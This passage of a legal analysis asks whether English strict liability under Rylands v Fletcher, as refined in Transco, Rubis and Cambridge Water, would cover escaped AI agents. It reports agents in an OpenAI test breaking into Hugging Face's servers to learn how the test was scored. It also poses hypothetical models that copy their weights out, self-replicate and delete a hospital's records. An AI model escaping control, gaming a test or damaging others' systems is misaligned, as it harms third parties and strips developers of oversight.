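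English law has also tended to treat software as intangible. Soyer and Tettenborn (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and civil liability*, conclude for that reason that AI on its own is almost certainly not a "product" under the consumer protection statute. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), the Court of Appeal refused to let a company keep a customer's database as security for an unpaid bill, because nobody can physically possess a database. Parliament confirmed in 2025 that digital things can be property, but it did not make them tangible. A claimant could point out that a model's weights always exist in some physical form, such as electric charges in a memory chip, but the chip stays where it is when the model is copied over a network.

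### Whether the reason for the rule covers code

A claimant whose case does not fit the wording of the old decisions can appeal to the Privy Council's reason for the rule, that whoever creates the risk should bear it. On this reasoning, it should not matter whether the danger travels through a mine shaft or a network cable. The developer decided to build and test the agent, and the company whose servers it wrecked had no say in that decision. The UK Human Rights Blog accepts that an escaped agent able to conspire with others is certainly "likely to do mischief" in Blackburn J's sense.

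The Privy Council's discussion of personal injury supports this approach. Several judges in *Transco* had said that the rule protects only interests in land and so does not cover death or injury. The Privy Council doubted this, because the reason for the rule applies at least as strongly to people as to buildings. Its example was the 1966 disaster at Aberfan in Wales, when a heap of colliery waste slid down a mountain and killed 144 people, most of them children. If the rule protected only land, the owners of the heap would be strictly liable for the damage to the school it buried but not for the deaths of the children inside. The judges left the point open, but their reasoning shows that a court may question an old limit when it conflicts with the purpose of the rule.

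This reasoning would also have allowed Norah Read to win, since she had no part in creating the danger from the shells, but she lost. The judges in her case must have thought that creating a risk is not enough by itself, and no later English court has overruled them. The Privy Council also described the rule as protecting people "in the vicinity" of the danger. Polluted water has travelled more than a mile underground, but an agent with an internet connection can reach a computer on another continent as easily as one next door.

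Senior judges have also said repeatedly that any new strict liability should come from Parliament. In the House of Lords, Lord Bingham adopted Lord Goff's explanation that a statute can identify the activities it covers, so that the people who carry them on know their legal position. The Privy Council defended the protection the rule already gives, but thought it might now be desirable to leave further expansion to the legislature.

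An English trial judge would therefore probably hold that code falls outside the rule. The claimant would have a better chance if the agent's commands caused physical damage, for example by opening a valve and flooding a neighbour's land, because the judge would then have to stretch only one part of the rule.

### Rented data centres

A developer would not avoid liability just because it runs its models on machines in someone else's building, as many AI companies do. The Privy Council held that the defendant need not own or occupy the land if it brought the dangerous thing there and kept it on its own account. The reservoir in the original case stood on land that belonged to Lord Wilton, who had some arrangement with Rylands, and the judges treated the land as Rylands's for this purpose. The Privy Council also cited an earlier decision that the rule applied to a gas company whose mains ran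 under a city's streets.

In *Rigby v Chief Constable of Northamptonshire* (1985), Mr Justice Taylor also saw no difference in principle between letting a man-eating tiger escape from your land and letting it escape "from the back of your wagon parked on the highway". On that approach, an AI agent's escape from a rented server would be treated like the tiger's escape from the wagon.

The answer is less clear when an agent attacks another customer of the same data centre. The two companies may be using the same physical computer, in which case nothing passes "from one tenement to another". *Hale v Jennings* (1938) may help the victim. A chair broke loose from a fairground ride and injured a woman who ran a neighbouring stall, and the Court of Appeal held the ride's operator strictly liable although both had pitches on the same fairground. Customers who share a data centre are like stallholders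 in that each controls only its own part, but a share of a computer, unlike a fairground pitch, is not land.

One of Lord Justice Ward's conditions for liability in *Gore* was that the escape must damage the claimant's rights in land. A business that keeps its records on rented servers has no rights in the land where the damage occurs. If the courts insist on this condition, it would defeat many AI claims even where the agent had plainly escaped.

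### Deliberate release

*Rigby* is better known for its treatment of deliberate releases. The police fired a canister of CS gas into a gunsmith's shop to drive out an armed man who had broken in, and the canister set the shop on fire. The owner won in negligence because the police had no firefighting equipment standing by, but the claim under Rylands failed. Mr Justice Taylor was inclined to think that the rule covers escapes and not deliberate releases, which he saw as a matter for trespass.

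This would not help OpenAI with the Hugging Face breach. Mr Justice Taylor was concerned with what the defendant meant to do, and nobody at OpenAI let the agents out. The agents may have broken out on purpose, if an agent can have purposes, but that would not make the escape OpenAI's intention.

It matters far more in Scenario 4, where a company supplies an agent to customers and wants it to be used. The company can say that it released the agent, so nothing escaped. But a tiger that its keeper deliberately takes onto the highway in a wagon still escapes when it gets out of the wagon. Companies often give their agents limits, such as a maximum sum to spend or a list of systems they may use. If an agent gets around those limits and damages a stranger's computer, a court could similarly say that it had escaped from its keeper's control, even though it was already at large on the internet. If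 the agent stays within its limits and still does harm that nobody expected, that would not be an escape under any of the cases. A user who gave an agent a payment card and lost money when it bought the wrong thing is in an even weaker position, since nothing went beyond the user's own affairs.

The limit on deliberate release is most awkward when a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models, and one locks its model away while the other publishes its weights. If both models cause the same damage, only the developer that tried to contain its model could face strict liability for an escape.

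Older authority suggests that *Rigby* may have stated the limit too broadly. Blackburn J's examples included fumes from an alkali works, which such factories gave off in normal operation, and the tramway in Leeds sent its current into the ground by design. Both releases were deliberate, but neither was aimed at anyone. The police in *Rigby*, by contrast, fired their canister straight into the claimant's shop. A court could confine the limit to releases aimed at the claimant's property. The rule would then cover the developer that published its weights, if it covers code at all.

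If courts follow *Rigby* as it stands, the law of trespass will not fill the gap it leaves. The Privy Council described trespass to land as an intentional act that directly intrudes on somebody else's land, and a developer that publishes a model does not intend any particular intrusion. Trespass to goods, which protects movable property such as computers, looks more promising. In *Al-Masarir v Saudi Arabia* (2026), the High Court held Saudi Arabia liable for infecting a critic's phones with spyware. But Saudi Arabia acted deliberately, and according to the UK Human Rights Blog, there is no known current case on unintentional entry into a victim's database. Without such a case, a person harmed by a published model would probably have to prove negligence.

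## Rubis Bahamas v Russell: which activities are special, and who is responsible

Even if a court accepts that an AI agent can escape, the person it harms must also show that the defendant put land to a non-natural use and is the right party to sue. The Privy Council ruled on both points in March 2026 in *Rubis Bahamas v Russell*, the petrol case. It rejected the argument that a use is non-natural only if it is unusual for the defendant's type of business. That test would have favoured AI laboratories, because almost everything they do is normal for their business.

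### The leak in Nassau

In 2012 Rubis bought the assets of Texaco's Bahamian business, including a service station in Nassau, and leased the station to a company called Fiorente. About two weeks after the lease began, a pipe feeding one of the pumps started to leak. About 24,000 gallons of petrol escaped before anyone repaired it in January 2013.

Lillian Russell owned a property across the road. A leak in 1994 had made her well water undrinkable and spoiled her fruit trees. She claimed that the 2012 leak had polluted her land again. The trial judge awarded her $692,825 for both leaks. The Bahamian Court of Appeal reduced the award to $159,450, holding that any claim about the 1994 leak should have been brought against Texaco and was too late anyway.

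There was little evidence that petrol from the second leak had reached Russell's property. Consultants working for a government commission had sunk 58 wells to trace the pollution, and their maps showed it stopping short of her property. Her own expert found traces of petrol chemicals in her groundwater, but they were far below his own clean-up thresholds and he did not say which leak they came from. The trial judge did not weigh any of this evidence because he wrongly thought that Rubis could no longer dispute the point after its lawyers had failed to put it to her expert in cross-examination.

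The Privy Council held that Rubis was strictly liable for any damage caused by the 2012 leak, and sent the case back for a judge to decide whether the leak had caused any. It also urged the parties to settle, because they must already have spent far more on the case than Russell could hope to recover. If agents from two laboratories entered a company's servers, the company could run into the same trouble, since it would have to show which intrusion did which damage.

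### From a wash-basin to a water pipe

The modern meaning of non-natural use comes from *Rickards v Lothian* (1913), an Australian appeal to the Privy Council. Someone had blocked a wash-basin on the top floor of a building and left the tap running, and the water damaged books in a storeroom two floors below. The claim failed because a stranger had caused the flood, but also because Lord Moulton said strict liability requires "some special use bringing with it increased danger to others". It does not apply to the ordinary use of land, or to a use that is "proper for the general benefit of the community". Running water had become almost a necessity of town life, and he thought it unreasonable to hold people liable for every leak.

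Lord Moulton left it unclear whether a use is special simply because it is dangerous, or whether it must also be unusual. The answer makes no difference for a wash-basin, but it matters a great deal for a petrol station, which is both dangerous and common.

The House of Lords discussed the point in *Transco* but did not have to settle it. The council's three-inch pipe, which carried water to a block of 66 flats, leaked unnoticed for a long time, and Transco spent £93,681 restoring the embankment under its gas main. All five judges agreed that such a pipe posed no exceptional risk, so the council was not liable whichever meaning was right.

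Lord Bingham thought a claimant had to show that the defendant had done something he recognised, or ought to have recognised, as creating "an exceptionally high risk of danger or mischief" if there was an escape, and that the use was "extraordinary and unusual" for the place and time. On this view, strict liability can stop applying to an activity as it becomes familiar.

Lord Hoffmann treated the two conditions as one, because he regarded a natural use as the opposite of a use that creates an increased risk. As a practical guide, he suggested asking whether the claimant could reasonably have been expected to insure against the damage. He reasoned that property insurance is cheap, and that it makes little sense to spend heavily on litigation to move an ordinary insured loss from one party to another. He therefore thought Transco should have insured its gas main.

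Lord Hobhouse, in the same case, called the insurance argument unsound because premiums cost money and some risks can't be insured at any sensible price. He compared it to saying that no careless driver should have to pay for an accident because sensible people take out comprehensive cover. Academic lawyers criticised it too. In *Interesting cases* (Tettenborn and Neyers, 2003), an email exchange in the days after the judgment, Neyers called the reliance on insurance "unhelpful and rather silly". Tettenborn added that his own household policy covered nearly every risk of this type except nuclear meltdown. If most people are as well insured as he was, the rule would apply to almost nothing under Lord Hoffmann's guide. In AI cases, the guide would count against any business that could have bought insurance against hacking, however dangerous the agent that attacked it.

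Lord Bingham's version had more influence. In *Gore*, two of the three judges relied on it when they held that keeping 3,000 tyres was not unusual for a tyre-fitter on a trading estate. An AI developer could similarly argue that keeping a model that can hack is not unusual for an AI developer.

### The test in Rubis

Rubis accepted that petrol is exceptionally dangerous if it escapes. It argued in its defence that service stations are common in Nassau, including in residential areas, and that nothing about this one was unusual. That is a good defence if strict liability applies only to uses that are unusual for their time and place.

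The Privy Council decided that a use of land is special, or non-natural, if the activity is specialised, meaning that a large proportion of people do not carry it on, and is exceptionally dangerous if something escapes. Nassau has plenty of service stations, but only a small number of its people store petrol in bulk. Rubis's use of the land was therefore non-natural.

Rubis had relied on an argument from reciprocity, which its lawyers took from a textbook passage by the tort scholar Donal Nolan. If everyone in a town does the same risky thing, each person imposes a risk on the neighbours and bears a similar risk from them. Strict liability would make each person pay for the harm they cause instead of the harm they suffer, but over time the two amounts would be roughly equal. Since nothing would be gained, people should put up with such risks unless somebody has been careless. The idea goes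 back to Baron Bramwell, who in 1862 used a rule of "give and take, live and let live" to explain why neighbours must tolerate each other's burning weeds and noisy repairs.

The judges accepted this reasoning for household plumbing, which nearly everyone has and which is not especially dangerous, but rejected it for the bulk storage of petrol. Russell did not keep thousands of gallons of fuel under her garden, so Rubis exposed her to a risk without facing a comparable one from her. She might have to put up with headlights and the noise of cars at night, but those are much less serious than a polluted well.

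It therefore does not help a defendant that other businesses do the same. The tannery in *Cambridge Water* stood in an industrial village where people had tanned leather for more than 350 years, and Lord Goff still regarded its storage of chemicals as "an almost classic case of non-natural use". It is no fairer for neighbours to bear the cost when they are surrounded by several dangerous businesses.

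The usefulness of an activity is no defence. Judges had been moving away from Lord Moulton's phrase about the benefit of the community for some time, partly because it had led some earlier judges to suggest that making explosive shells might be an ordinary use of land in wartime. The Privy Council dropped the phrase altogether. A court deciding a private claim, unlike a planning authority, is not equipped to decide whether a business is good for a district. Even if a petrol station benefits the whole town, that does not justify making the one household with a polluted well bear the loss.

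Rubis also cited American courts that have refused to impose strict liability for petrol tanks, partly because care can make them safe. The judges held that this reason does not apply under the English rule, which treats care as irrelevant.

If nearly everyone took up an exceptionally dangerous activity, it would no longer be specialised, and under the judges' wording the rule would not apply. The judges asked why the fact that an activity is common should protect someone who does something exceptionally dangerous. They cited the economist Steven Shavell, who thinks it should not, but they kept the requirement that the activity be specialised.

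### Training and testing a frontier model

Very few organisations train models at the frontier, so the activity is specialised. OpenAI's complaint that the Attorney General had singled it out over a problem shared by every major laboratory would be irrelevant here. A developer also could not defend itself by saying that it tests models for dangerous abilities to protect the public. That may well be true, and it may be a good reason to allow the tests to continue, but under *Rubis* the developer would still be liable for an escape.

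A government testing centre might be treated differently. Public bodies can be liable under the rule, but as Lord Hoffmann pointed out in *Transco*, a body doing work authorised by statute is normally liable only for negligence, unless the statute provides otherwise. Parliament could therefore remove strict liability, perhaps unintentionally, by passing a law authorising a centre to keep and test dangerous models.

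Most of the argument in a case against a developer would be about danger. The court assumes that the escape has happened, "however unlikely an escape may have been thought to be" in Lord Bingham's words, and asks how likely it was to do damage and how severe that damage was likely to be. Suppose a developer proves that it kept a model behind several layers of isolation, and that its engineers honestly and reasonably put the chance of a break-out at one in a million. This would be excellent evidence in a negligence case. It does not help under the rule in *Rylands*, because isolating a model, like storing petrol in a very good tank, does not reduce the damage it is likely to do if it escapes.

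A better argument for the developer is that its model could not have done much harm once it escaped. That would be true of many models, such as one trained to forecast the weather or a chatbot that can barely write working code. OpenAI would struggle to make this argument about the models that broke into Hugging Face.

Safeguards could count in the developer's favour if they limit what the model does after it escapes. When developers train a model to refuse hacking requests, the tendency to refuse is part of the weights and goes wherever a copy goes, much as a diluted chemical stays dilute when it leaks. A filter that runs as a separate program on the developer's servers stays behind if someone or something copies the weights. A court that followed this reasoning would give the developer credit for the refusal training but not for the filter, at least in Scenario 2. The credit might be small,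 because whoever obtains a copy can often train the refusals away.

Unlike petrol, which pollutes a well when it reaches it, a copied model does nothing until it is running on suitable hardware. A judge might therefore conclude that serious damage was possible but not likely enough for strict liability. What was known at the time would also matter, because Lord Bingham asked what the defendant recognised or ought to have recognised. A developer whose model escaped at the start of 2026 would therefore have a better argument than one whose model escaped that summer, after researchers had shown that models could replicate themselves.

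A developer in Scenario 3 might also rely on *Transco* to argue that it kept only one small program, and that the thousands of copies came later. Lord Walker observed in that case that the council's pipe held very little water at any one moment. A great deal had seeped out by the end, but the council, unlike Rylands, had not gathered it on purpose. The developer's argument seems unlikely to succeed if it knew that the program could copy itself. That ability makes the program dangerous, whereas nobody would have seen a special hazard in the council's pipe.

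### Hosting a model, and using an agent for ordinary work

Running a large data centre is specialised work, but most of what customers store there could not attack anyone. Whether the host's activity is exceptionally dangerous therefore depends on what it is hosting, which it may not know. Cloud companies rent out computing power and do not usually inspect what runs on it. If a customer secretly tests a hacking model on rented machines, the host can say that it neither recognised the danger nor had reason to. A host that has contracted to run a named developer's most capable systems could not use that defence.

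An accountant who uses an agent to send out invoices is much less likely to be strictly liable. OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, though many of them have only chatted with a model, not used an agent. The judges in *Rubis* also did not say what share of people counts as a large proportion. Still, using AI for everyday office tasks is much closer to having a wash-basin than to storing petrol. Such use is also not exceptionally dangerous, as far as anyone knows, so the claim would fail on that condition too.

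In *Musgrove v Pandelis* (1919), where a car caught fire in a garage, the court treated a car with petrol in its tank as a dangerous thing. Lord Walker cited the case in *Transco* as an example of an innovation that people once thought dangerous and now regard as a basic necessity. But the popularity of cars did not help Rubis, even though its whole business was selling fuel to ordinary drivers. Similarly, a developer cannot rely on the popularity of its products to show that training models and keeping the weights are ordinary activities, because its customers do neither.

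The outcome would depend largely on how a court described the defendant's activity. "Using an AI agent" sounds ordinary, but few people set hundreds of agents to probe other companies' networks for weaknesses, and a firm that did so could cause serious harm if the agents strayed. A chemical company that lets an agent control its valves is already carrying on a dangerous activity, with or without AI. In the typical case in Scenario 4, a customer's agent does ordinary work and causes a harm nobody had thought of. That case falls outside the rule both because the activity is not special and because nothing escapes.

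### Who is responsible

Rubis also argued that the person liable was its tenant, Fiorente, which had bought the fuel and occupied the station. But the Privy Council asks who brought the dangerous thing onto the land and kept it there on their own account, so occupation does not decide the matter. This test excludes a contractor who only follows instructions and a person who only gives permission. Lord Wilton, for example, owned the land under the reservoir, but the judges did not think Fletcher could have sued him.

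They then went through the lease, which obliged Fiorente to run the premises as a service station, stay open around the clock, and buy a minimum amount of fuel each month, all of it from Rubis. Fiorente checked for losses every day and did the routine maintenance. But Rubis had supplied all the equipment, and only Rubis or a contractor it approved could repair the tanks. Rubis could also inspect, test or replace them. Together, these terms meant that Rubis had caused the fuel to be there and largely controlled how safely it was kept.

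Fiorente might have been liable too. Nobody had sued it, so the judges left the question open, but they confirmed that more than one party can be responsible for the same escape. In *Rainham Chemical Works v Belvedere Fish Guano* (1921), the House of Lords held both a company and two of its directors liable for an explosion at a munitions works. The directors had leased the site and personally contracted with the government to make explosives there. That precedent might be relevant to the founders of a small AI company, though a director who only votes at board meetings has done much less than those two.

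No court has applied this test to AI, but some of the results are fairly easy to predict. A developer that trains a model and keeps the weights for its own business is responsible for them. If it hires a firm to run safety tests under its direction, that firm is in the same position as the contractors in Rylands and would be liable only for its own negligence. An independent research group that obtains a model and keeps it to test for its own purposes could be strictly liable if the model escaped.

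A cloud host that only rents out machines resembles Lord Wilton, though it has more control than he did because it maintains the hardware and often the network meant to contain the model. In *Rubis*, however, the reasoning relied equally on Rubis's control over the equipment and its requirement that the fuel be there. A host is more exposed when it offers the model to its own customers, sets the terms of use and runs the service itself, because it is then doing more than letting somebody else use its property.

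A deployer's liability depends mainly on where the model runs. Usually, the developer keeps the weights and the deployer sends instructions over the internet. The developer decides what the deployer may do, controls the safeguards and can cut off access, so it has at least as much control over the model as Rubis had over the tanks. If the model escaped from the developer's systems, the deployer would bear little liability unless its own instructions had created the danger.

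A deployer that downloads published weights and runs them on its own machines has brought the model there and decides how to keep it. The developer did not require this and cannot inspect or repair the deployer's system. On the reasoning in *Rubis*, the deployer would be responsible for an escape from its machines. A developer that publishes its weights therefore has a second argument against strict liability, besides the argument that a deliberate release is not an escape. The victim may only have a claim against a small company that cannot pay.

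### How far English courts will follow it

Lady Rose, one of the five judges in *Rubis*, explained in a lecture a month later (*Same Law*, Rose 2026) that an English judge must not follow a Privy Council decision that conflicts with a binding English decision. The Supreme Court set this rule in *Willers v Joyce* (2016). It also allowed the Privy Council to direct that a particular judgment should represent the law of England and Wales, and the Privy Council did so in 2025 in a Bermudian case about privileged legal advice. The judgment in *Rubis* contains no such direction.

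That could matter because a High Court judge might feel bound by what two members of the Court of Appeal said in *Gore* about tyres being an ordinary use for the time and place, even though this was only one of several reasons for the decision. *Transco* is less of an obstacle, since the House of Lords did not need to decide whether a use must be unusual as well as dangerous. If the question reached the Supreme Court, it would probably follow *Rubis*, because most or all of the judges on any Privy Council panel come from that court, and Rose described the decision as likely to influence English law. Lord Moulton's test entered English law the same way, from a Privy Council case that the House of Lords later approved.

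Buckley (2026), in *New life for Rylands v Fletcher?*, recalls that judges had spent decades weakening the rule. According to New Law Journal's *Has Rylands v Fletcher come back from the dead?* (2026), he thinks the judgment could revive strict liability, especially where negligence is prohibitively hard to prove. It could also loosen the rule's link to private nuisance, since the judges doubted that the rule excludes personal injury. Insurance Day's *Fuel leaks and strict liability* (2026) points to the possible cost for businesses and their liability insurers. A revival is uncertain, though. In 2003 the lawyers in *Transco* could find no reported claim under the rule that had succeeded since the Second World War, and Russell has yet to prove any damage.

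In a claim against a frontier developer today, the choice between Lord Bingham's test and the one in *Rubis* may not decide the case. Training and testing the most capable models is still rare enough to count as extraordinary almost anywhere, and is certainly much rarer than fitting tyres. The choice will matter more if the practice spreads. A developer's position would improve under Lord Bingham's test as such laboratories became common on business parks, but would stay the same under *Rubis* until a large proportion of people were training dangerous models of their own.

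## Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather: harm of a kind nobody foresaw

A developer that cannot persuade a court that its work is ordinary may still have a defence, because a defendant is liable under the rule in *Rylands* only for damage of a kind that was reasonably foreseeable. The House of Lords established this limit in *Cambridge Water*, decided in December 1993 and usually cited by its 1994 report. A tannery's solvent had ruined a source of public drinking water, but the water company recovered nothing because nobody at the time had expected the solvent to reach the water.

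### The solvent under the tannery

Eastern Counties Leather had made fine leather in Sawston, a village near Cambridge, since 1879. It used perchloroethene (PCE), a solvent also common in dry-cleaning and household stain removers, to degrease pelts. Until 1976 the solvent came in 40-gallon drums, which workers moved by forklift and tipped into a machine, regularly spilling a little on the concrete floor. According to the House of Lords' decision in *Cambridge Water Company v Eastern Counties Leather Plc* (1993), at least 3,200 litres got into the ground over the years.

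PCE evaporates quickly and hardly dissolves in water, so anyone who thought about the spills would have expected the solvent to disappear into the air. But some of it seeped through the floor and sank into the chalk until it reached a less permeable layer about 50 metres down, where it collected in pools. It then dissolved slowly into the groundwater, which carried it at about eight metres a day towards a borehole 1.3 miles away.

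The Cambridge Water Company, which supplied about 275,000 people, bought that borehole in 1976. It tested the water first and found it wholesome, but nobody was looking for PCE at the time. The company began pumping for the public supply in 1979. In August 1983 a chemist at the laboratory that tested the company's water tested the tap water at his own home and found PCE in it. Samples from his taps and his neighbours' averaged 38.5 micrograms per litre, nearly four times the guideline that the World Health Organization published the following year. No one established that the water was dangerous to health, but new European standards were about to make it unlawful to supply. The company closed the borehole and spent nearly £1 million on another source.

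Cambridge Water sued in negligence, in nuisance and under the rule in Rylands, and lost on all three claims at trial. The judge found that, in or before 1976, a reasonable supervisor at the tannery would not have foreseen that the solvent would reach the groundwater, or that such small quantities would matter if they did. The only harm such a supervisor could have foreseen was that fumes from a large spill might overcome somebody.

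The Court of Appeal (1992) reversed that decision. It relied on *Ballard v Tomlinson* (1885), in which sewage from a printing house had fouled a brewery's well. The court held that a person who pollutes a neighbour's groundwater "acts at his peril", even if he could not have foreseen the result. It awarded the water company £1,064,886, plus £642,885 in interest.

The House of Lords restored the trial judge's result. Lord Goff, who gave the reasons, noted that Blackburn J had written in 1866 of things "likely to do mischief" and liability for "natural and anticipated consequences". These phrases suggested that the keeper must at least be able to tell that the thing is harmful. Lord Goff also regarded the rule as an extension of private nuisance, where claimants already had to show that the damage was foreseeable. People who suffer personal injury must normally show this too, and he saw no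 reason to treat landowners more generously.

Two older decisions suggested that a defendant could be liable for harm of a kind nobody foresaw. In *West v Bristol Tramways* (1908), fumes from creosoted paving blocks damaged the plants in a nursery garden beside a tramline. The tramway company had to pay, although people had used such blocks for several years without any known harm. In the *Rainham* explosives case of 1921, the chemical that caused the disaster had never been known to explode. Lord Goff thought these decisions too weak a basis for holding that foreseeability did not matter. If courts still followed the tramway case, an AI developer could be liable for a new kind of damage.

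The Independent reported that the judgment dismayed environmentalists and pleased industry. The Privy Council has since questioned parts of Lord Goff's historical account. In *Rubis* it quoted Simpson's objection that if *Rylands* had been a simple nuisance case, it would be hard to explain why it became a leading case. The Privy Council nevertheless restated, without criticism, that liability is limited to foreseeable types of harm.

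### The escape, the mechanism and the kind of damage

The keeper of a dangerous thing has a defence if nobody could have foreseen damage of the kind it caused. It is not a defence that the escape was unexpected, or that the thing did its damage in an unexpected way.

If the tannery had known that PCE makes water undrinkable, it would have been liable even if it had good reason to believe that none could get through its concrete floor. Lord Goff considered much the same case when he discussed non-natural use, and could not see why the tannery should be exempt. *Rubis* likewise treats the unlikelihood of an escape as irrelevant.

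The leading authority on harm caused in an unexpected way is the House of Lords' decision in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). In November 1958, Post Office workmen in Edinburgh went for a tea break and left an open manhole under a tent, with lighted paraffin lamps around it. Two boys aged eight and ten went in to explore. The younger knocked a lamp into the hole, where the paraffin turned to vapour and exploded. He fell in and was severely burned. The experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion.

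According to the article *Remoteness of Damages*, the Post Office's lawyer accepted that someone might have foreseen a minor burn but argued that a thirty-foot flame was different in kind. The judges disagreed, because a boy who plays with a paraffin lamp may well burn himself, and that is what happened. In Lord Reid's words, the lamp was "a known source of danger" that had "behaved in an unpredictable way". It didn't matter that the burns were much worse than anyone would have expected.

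*Hughes* was a negligence case, but Lord Goff took his limit from the same line of authority, so a judge applying *Rylands* would look to it for guidance. It weakens the case of a developer whose main argument is that its agent did something bizarre. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, predicts that developers will argue that a harm was unforeseeable because the chain of events was novel, complex or obscure. The article contends that this argument puts the responsibility in the wrong place. In England the argument would probably fail for the reason it failed in *Hughes*.

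In the Hugging Face breach, the damage was interference with somebody else's servers, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could do that. Few people would have guessed that the agents would attack another company to find out how a test was scored, but their reason for attacking is part of the mechanism rather than the kind of harm.

### How broadly to describe the damage

The mechanism of an accident is often hard to separate from the kind of damage it causes, because any accident can be described in more or less detail. In 1951 the ship *Wagon Mound* spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where welders were working, caught fire and burned the wharf. The trial judge found that those responsible for the ship could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. The oil had also congealed on the slipways and made them harder to use, but the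 wharf's owner did not claim for that.

In *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), the Privy Council held that the wharf owner could not recover for the fire. The spill had also caused some foreseeable damage, but this did not help the owner because a court must consider each kind of damage separately. If the judges had described the loss as "damage to a wharf by oil", the owner would probably have won.

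Five years later, in *The Wagon Mound (No 2)*, the same fire led to the opposite result. The owners of two ships that had burned at the wharf produced different evidence, and the Privy Council held that the ship's engineer should have recognised a small but real risk of fire. The wharf's owner had been in a more awkward position because its own welders had set the oil alight, so proving that the fire was foreseeable would have shown that it was careless too. A technology company that sues over an escaped agent could have a milder version of this problem. The more evidence it produces that the danger was widely known, the harder it is to explain why its own servers were poorly protected, and an English court can reduce its damages for that.

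Courts have described the damage much more broadly when a child was hurt. In *Jolley v Sutton* a council left an abandoned boat on its land, and two teenage boys jacked it up to repair it. The boat fell on one of them and left him paralysed. The Court of Appeal thought the council should have foreseen only that younger children might fall through the rotten wood. In 2000 the House of Lords decided, according to the case note *Jolley v Sutton*, that it was enough that the council should have foreseen that children might "meddle with the boat" and hurt themselves in some way, so the boy won.

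The council's conduct may have made that broad description easier to accept. It had nothing to gain by leaving the boat there and should have removed it whether or not it was dangerous, according to a summary of *Jolley v Sutton London Borough Council*. A defendant under the rule in *Rylands* may have done nothing wrong, so a judge has less reason to be generous to the claimant. Lord Goff described the harm fairly narrowly in *Cambridge Water*. The tannery could have foreseen that solvent fumes might injure someone, so "harm caused by solvent" was foreseeable, but he asked whether it could have foreseen the pollution of water.

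Suppose a model in Scenario 2 copies itself to an outside machine and from there breaks into a hospital's network. It deletes the patient records to make room for more copies of itself. Before the escape, many people had warned that AI systems might break into computers and damage data, but nobody had suggested that one would do so to free up disk space. If the hospital meets the rule's other requirements, the result depends on how the court describes the kind of harm that had to be foreseeable.

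| Description of the damage | Was it foreseeable? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of patient records because a model needed space for its copies | No | The hospital loses |
| Loss of data on a computer that an escaped model broke into | Yes, once developers knew that models could hack | The hospital wins |
| Harm from an AI system outside its developer's control | Yes, for many years | The hospital wins, and so would almost anyone else |

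The narrowest description includes the model's reason for deleting the records, which is irrelevant under *Hughes*. The broadest is too broad, because a description that general would have made the tannery liable. A court would therefore probably choose the middle one, which, like "burns", "damage by fire" and "polluted water", describes what happened to the victim but not how. But no precedent requires a judge to choose it. In *Jolley*, Lord Steyn remarked that the earlier cases had not definitively settled how much the manner and extent of an injury matter, so both sides will have room to argue.

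### When the damage must be foreseeable

Pools of the solvent PCE under the tannery were still leaking when the case reached the House of Lords. By then, the danger PCE posed to drinking water was well known. The House therefore had to consider whether the tannery was liable for damage done after the danger became known, even if it was not liable for the earlier damage.

Lord Goff held that the tannery was not liable, because nobody there could have foreseen this type of damage when it brought in, kept and used the solvent. By the time anyone could have foreseen it, the solvent had "passed beyond the control" of the tannery and was "irretrievably lost in the ground below". He thought the tannery's liability should then be no greater than in negligence. A court therefore looks at what the defendant ought to have known when it created the danger, even though the claimant cannot sue until the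 damage has happened.

For example, suppose that in March a model under test copies its weights to a stranger's server, where the developer can neither reach the copy nor shut it down. In June, researchers describe a kind of damage that nobody had thought of. In September, the copy does that damage to a company's systems.

Even if every other element of the claim is met, the company cannot recover under the rule in Rylands, because the damage was not foreseeable in March and by June the developer no longer controlled the copy, just as Eastern Counties Leather no longer controlled the solvent.

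Negligence might help the company, because the developer has known about the danger since June. Lord Goff compared the tannery's position with that of the landowner in *Leakey v National Trust* (1980), who knew that an unstable hill was slipping onto the neighbours' property and had to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The developer might similarly have to warn likely victims, publish details that would help other companies recognise the copy, or ask the owner of the server to delete it. The company would have a reasonable claim if the developer did nothing all summer, but would bear the loss if the developer took all of these steps and the copy still got through.

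Small changes to the facts could reverse the result under Rylands. If the copy depended on a cloud account that the developer was paying for and could have closed in June, the developer had not lost control, and the company could argue that the developer had knowingly kept a dangerous thing running. The result could also change if the developer still had the original model and a second copy got out in July. Lord Goff treated keeping the solvent, as well as bringing it in, as part of creating the danger, so a court would judge the second escape by what the developer knew in July. The company would then have to prove that the July copy did the damage, which could be very difficult if the two copies were identical.

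Oddly, this reasoning may also leave a developer that loses its model completely better off than one that keeps some control over the copy. The result was fair to the tannery, which could do very little about pools 50 metres underground. An escaped program is likely to be easier to reach, at least in the first hours or days, because it needs electricity, hardware and usually a network connection that somebody else can cut off. A court should therefore be slower to accept that a developer has irretrievably lost it.

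### Whether AI developers have already foreseen the damage

Alignment researchers worry about models that deceive their developers, copy themselves or resist being shut down. A court could find these failures foreseeable even though they are unlike earlier accidents, because people have been writing about them for years, including people at the companies that a victim would sue.

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that outside testers had checked whether the model could replicate itself and acquire resources. Later that year, its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities, discussed models that might copy out their own weights. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish such frameworks. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously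 injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in certain types of incident, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight or a model evading its developer's or user's control.

A claimant could cite that definition to argue that the harm was foreseeable, but it would not bind an English court. It identifies only the foreseeable risks that the statute covers, and does not establish that every accident of this sort is foreseeable.

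Much of this evidence also concerns things that the claimant does not have to prove were foreseeable. "Loss of control" describes an escape, and warnings about deception are mostly about how an escape happens. The useful passages identify the damage, such as lost data, stolen credentials, disabled machines or injured people. Incident reports are particularly valuable because they record damage that has already happened. Since OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face breach, no developer could plausibly claim that interference with another company's servers was an unforeseeable result of letting a hacking agent escape.

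The foreseeability limit therefore exempts fewer AI failures than it appears to. In Scenarios 1 to 3, the agents may behave in new ways, but the victims are likely to suffer familiar kinds of damage. A developer would need the defence most in Scenario 4, where the kind of damage is new by definition, but the victim's claim would usually fail there anyway because nothing has escaped.

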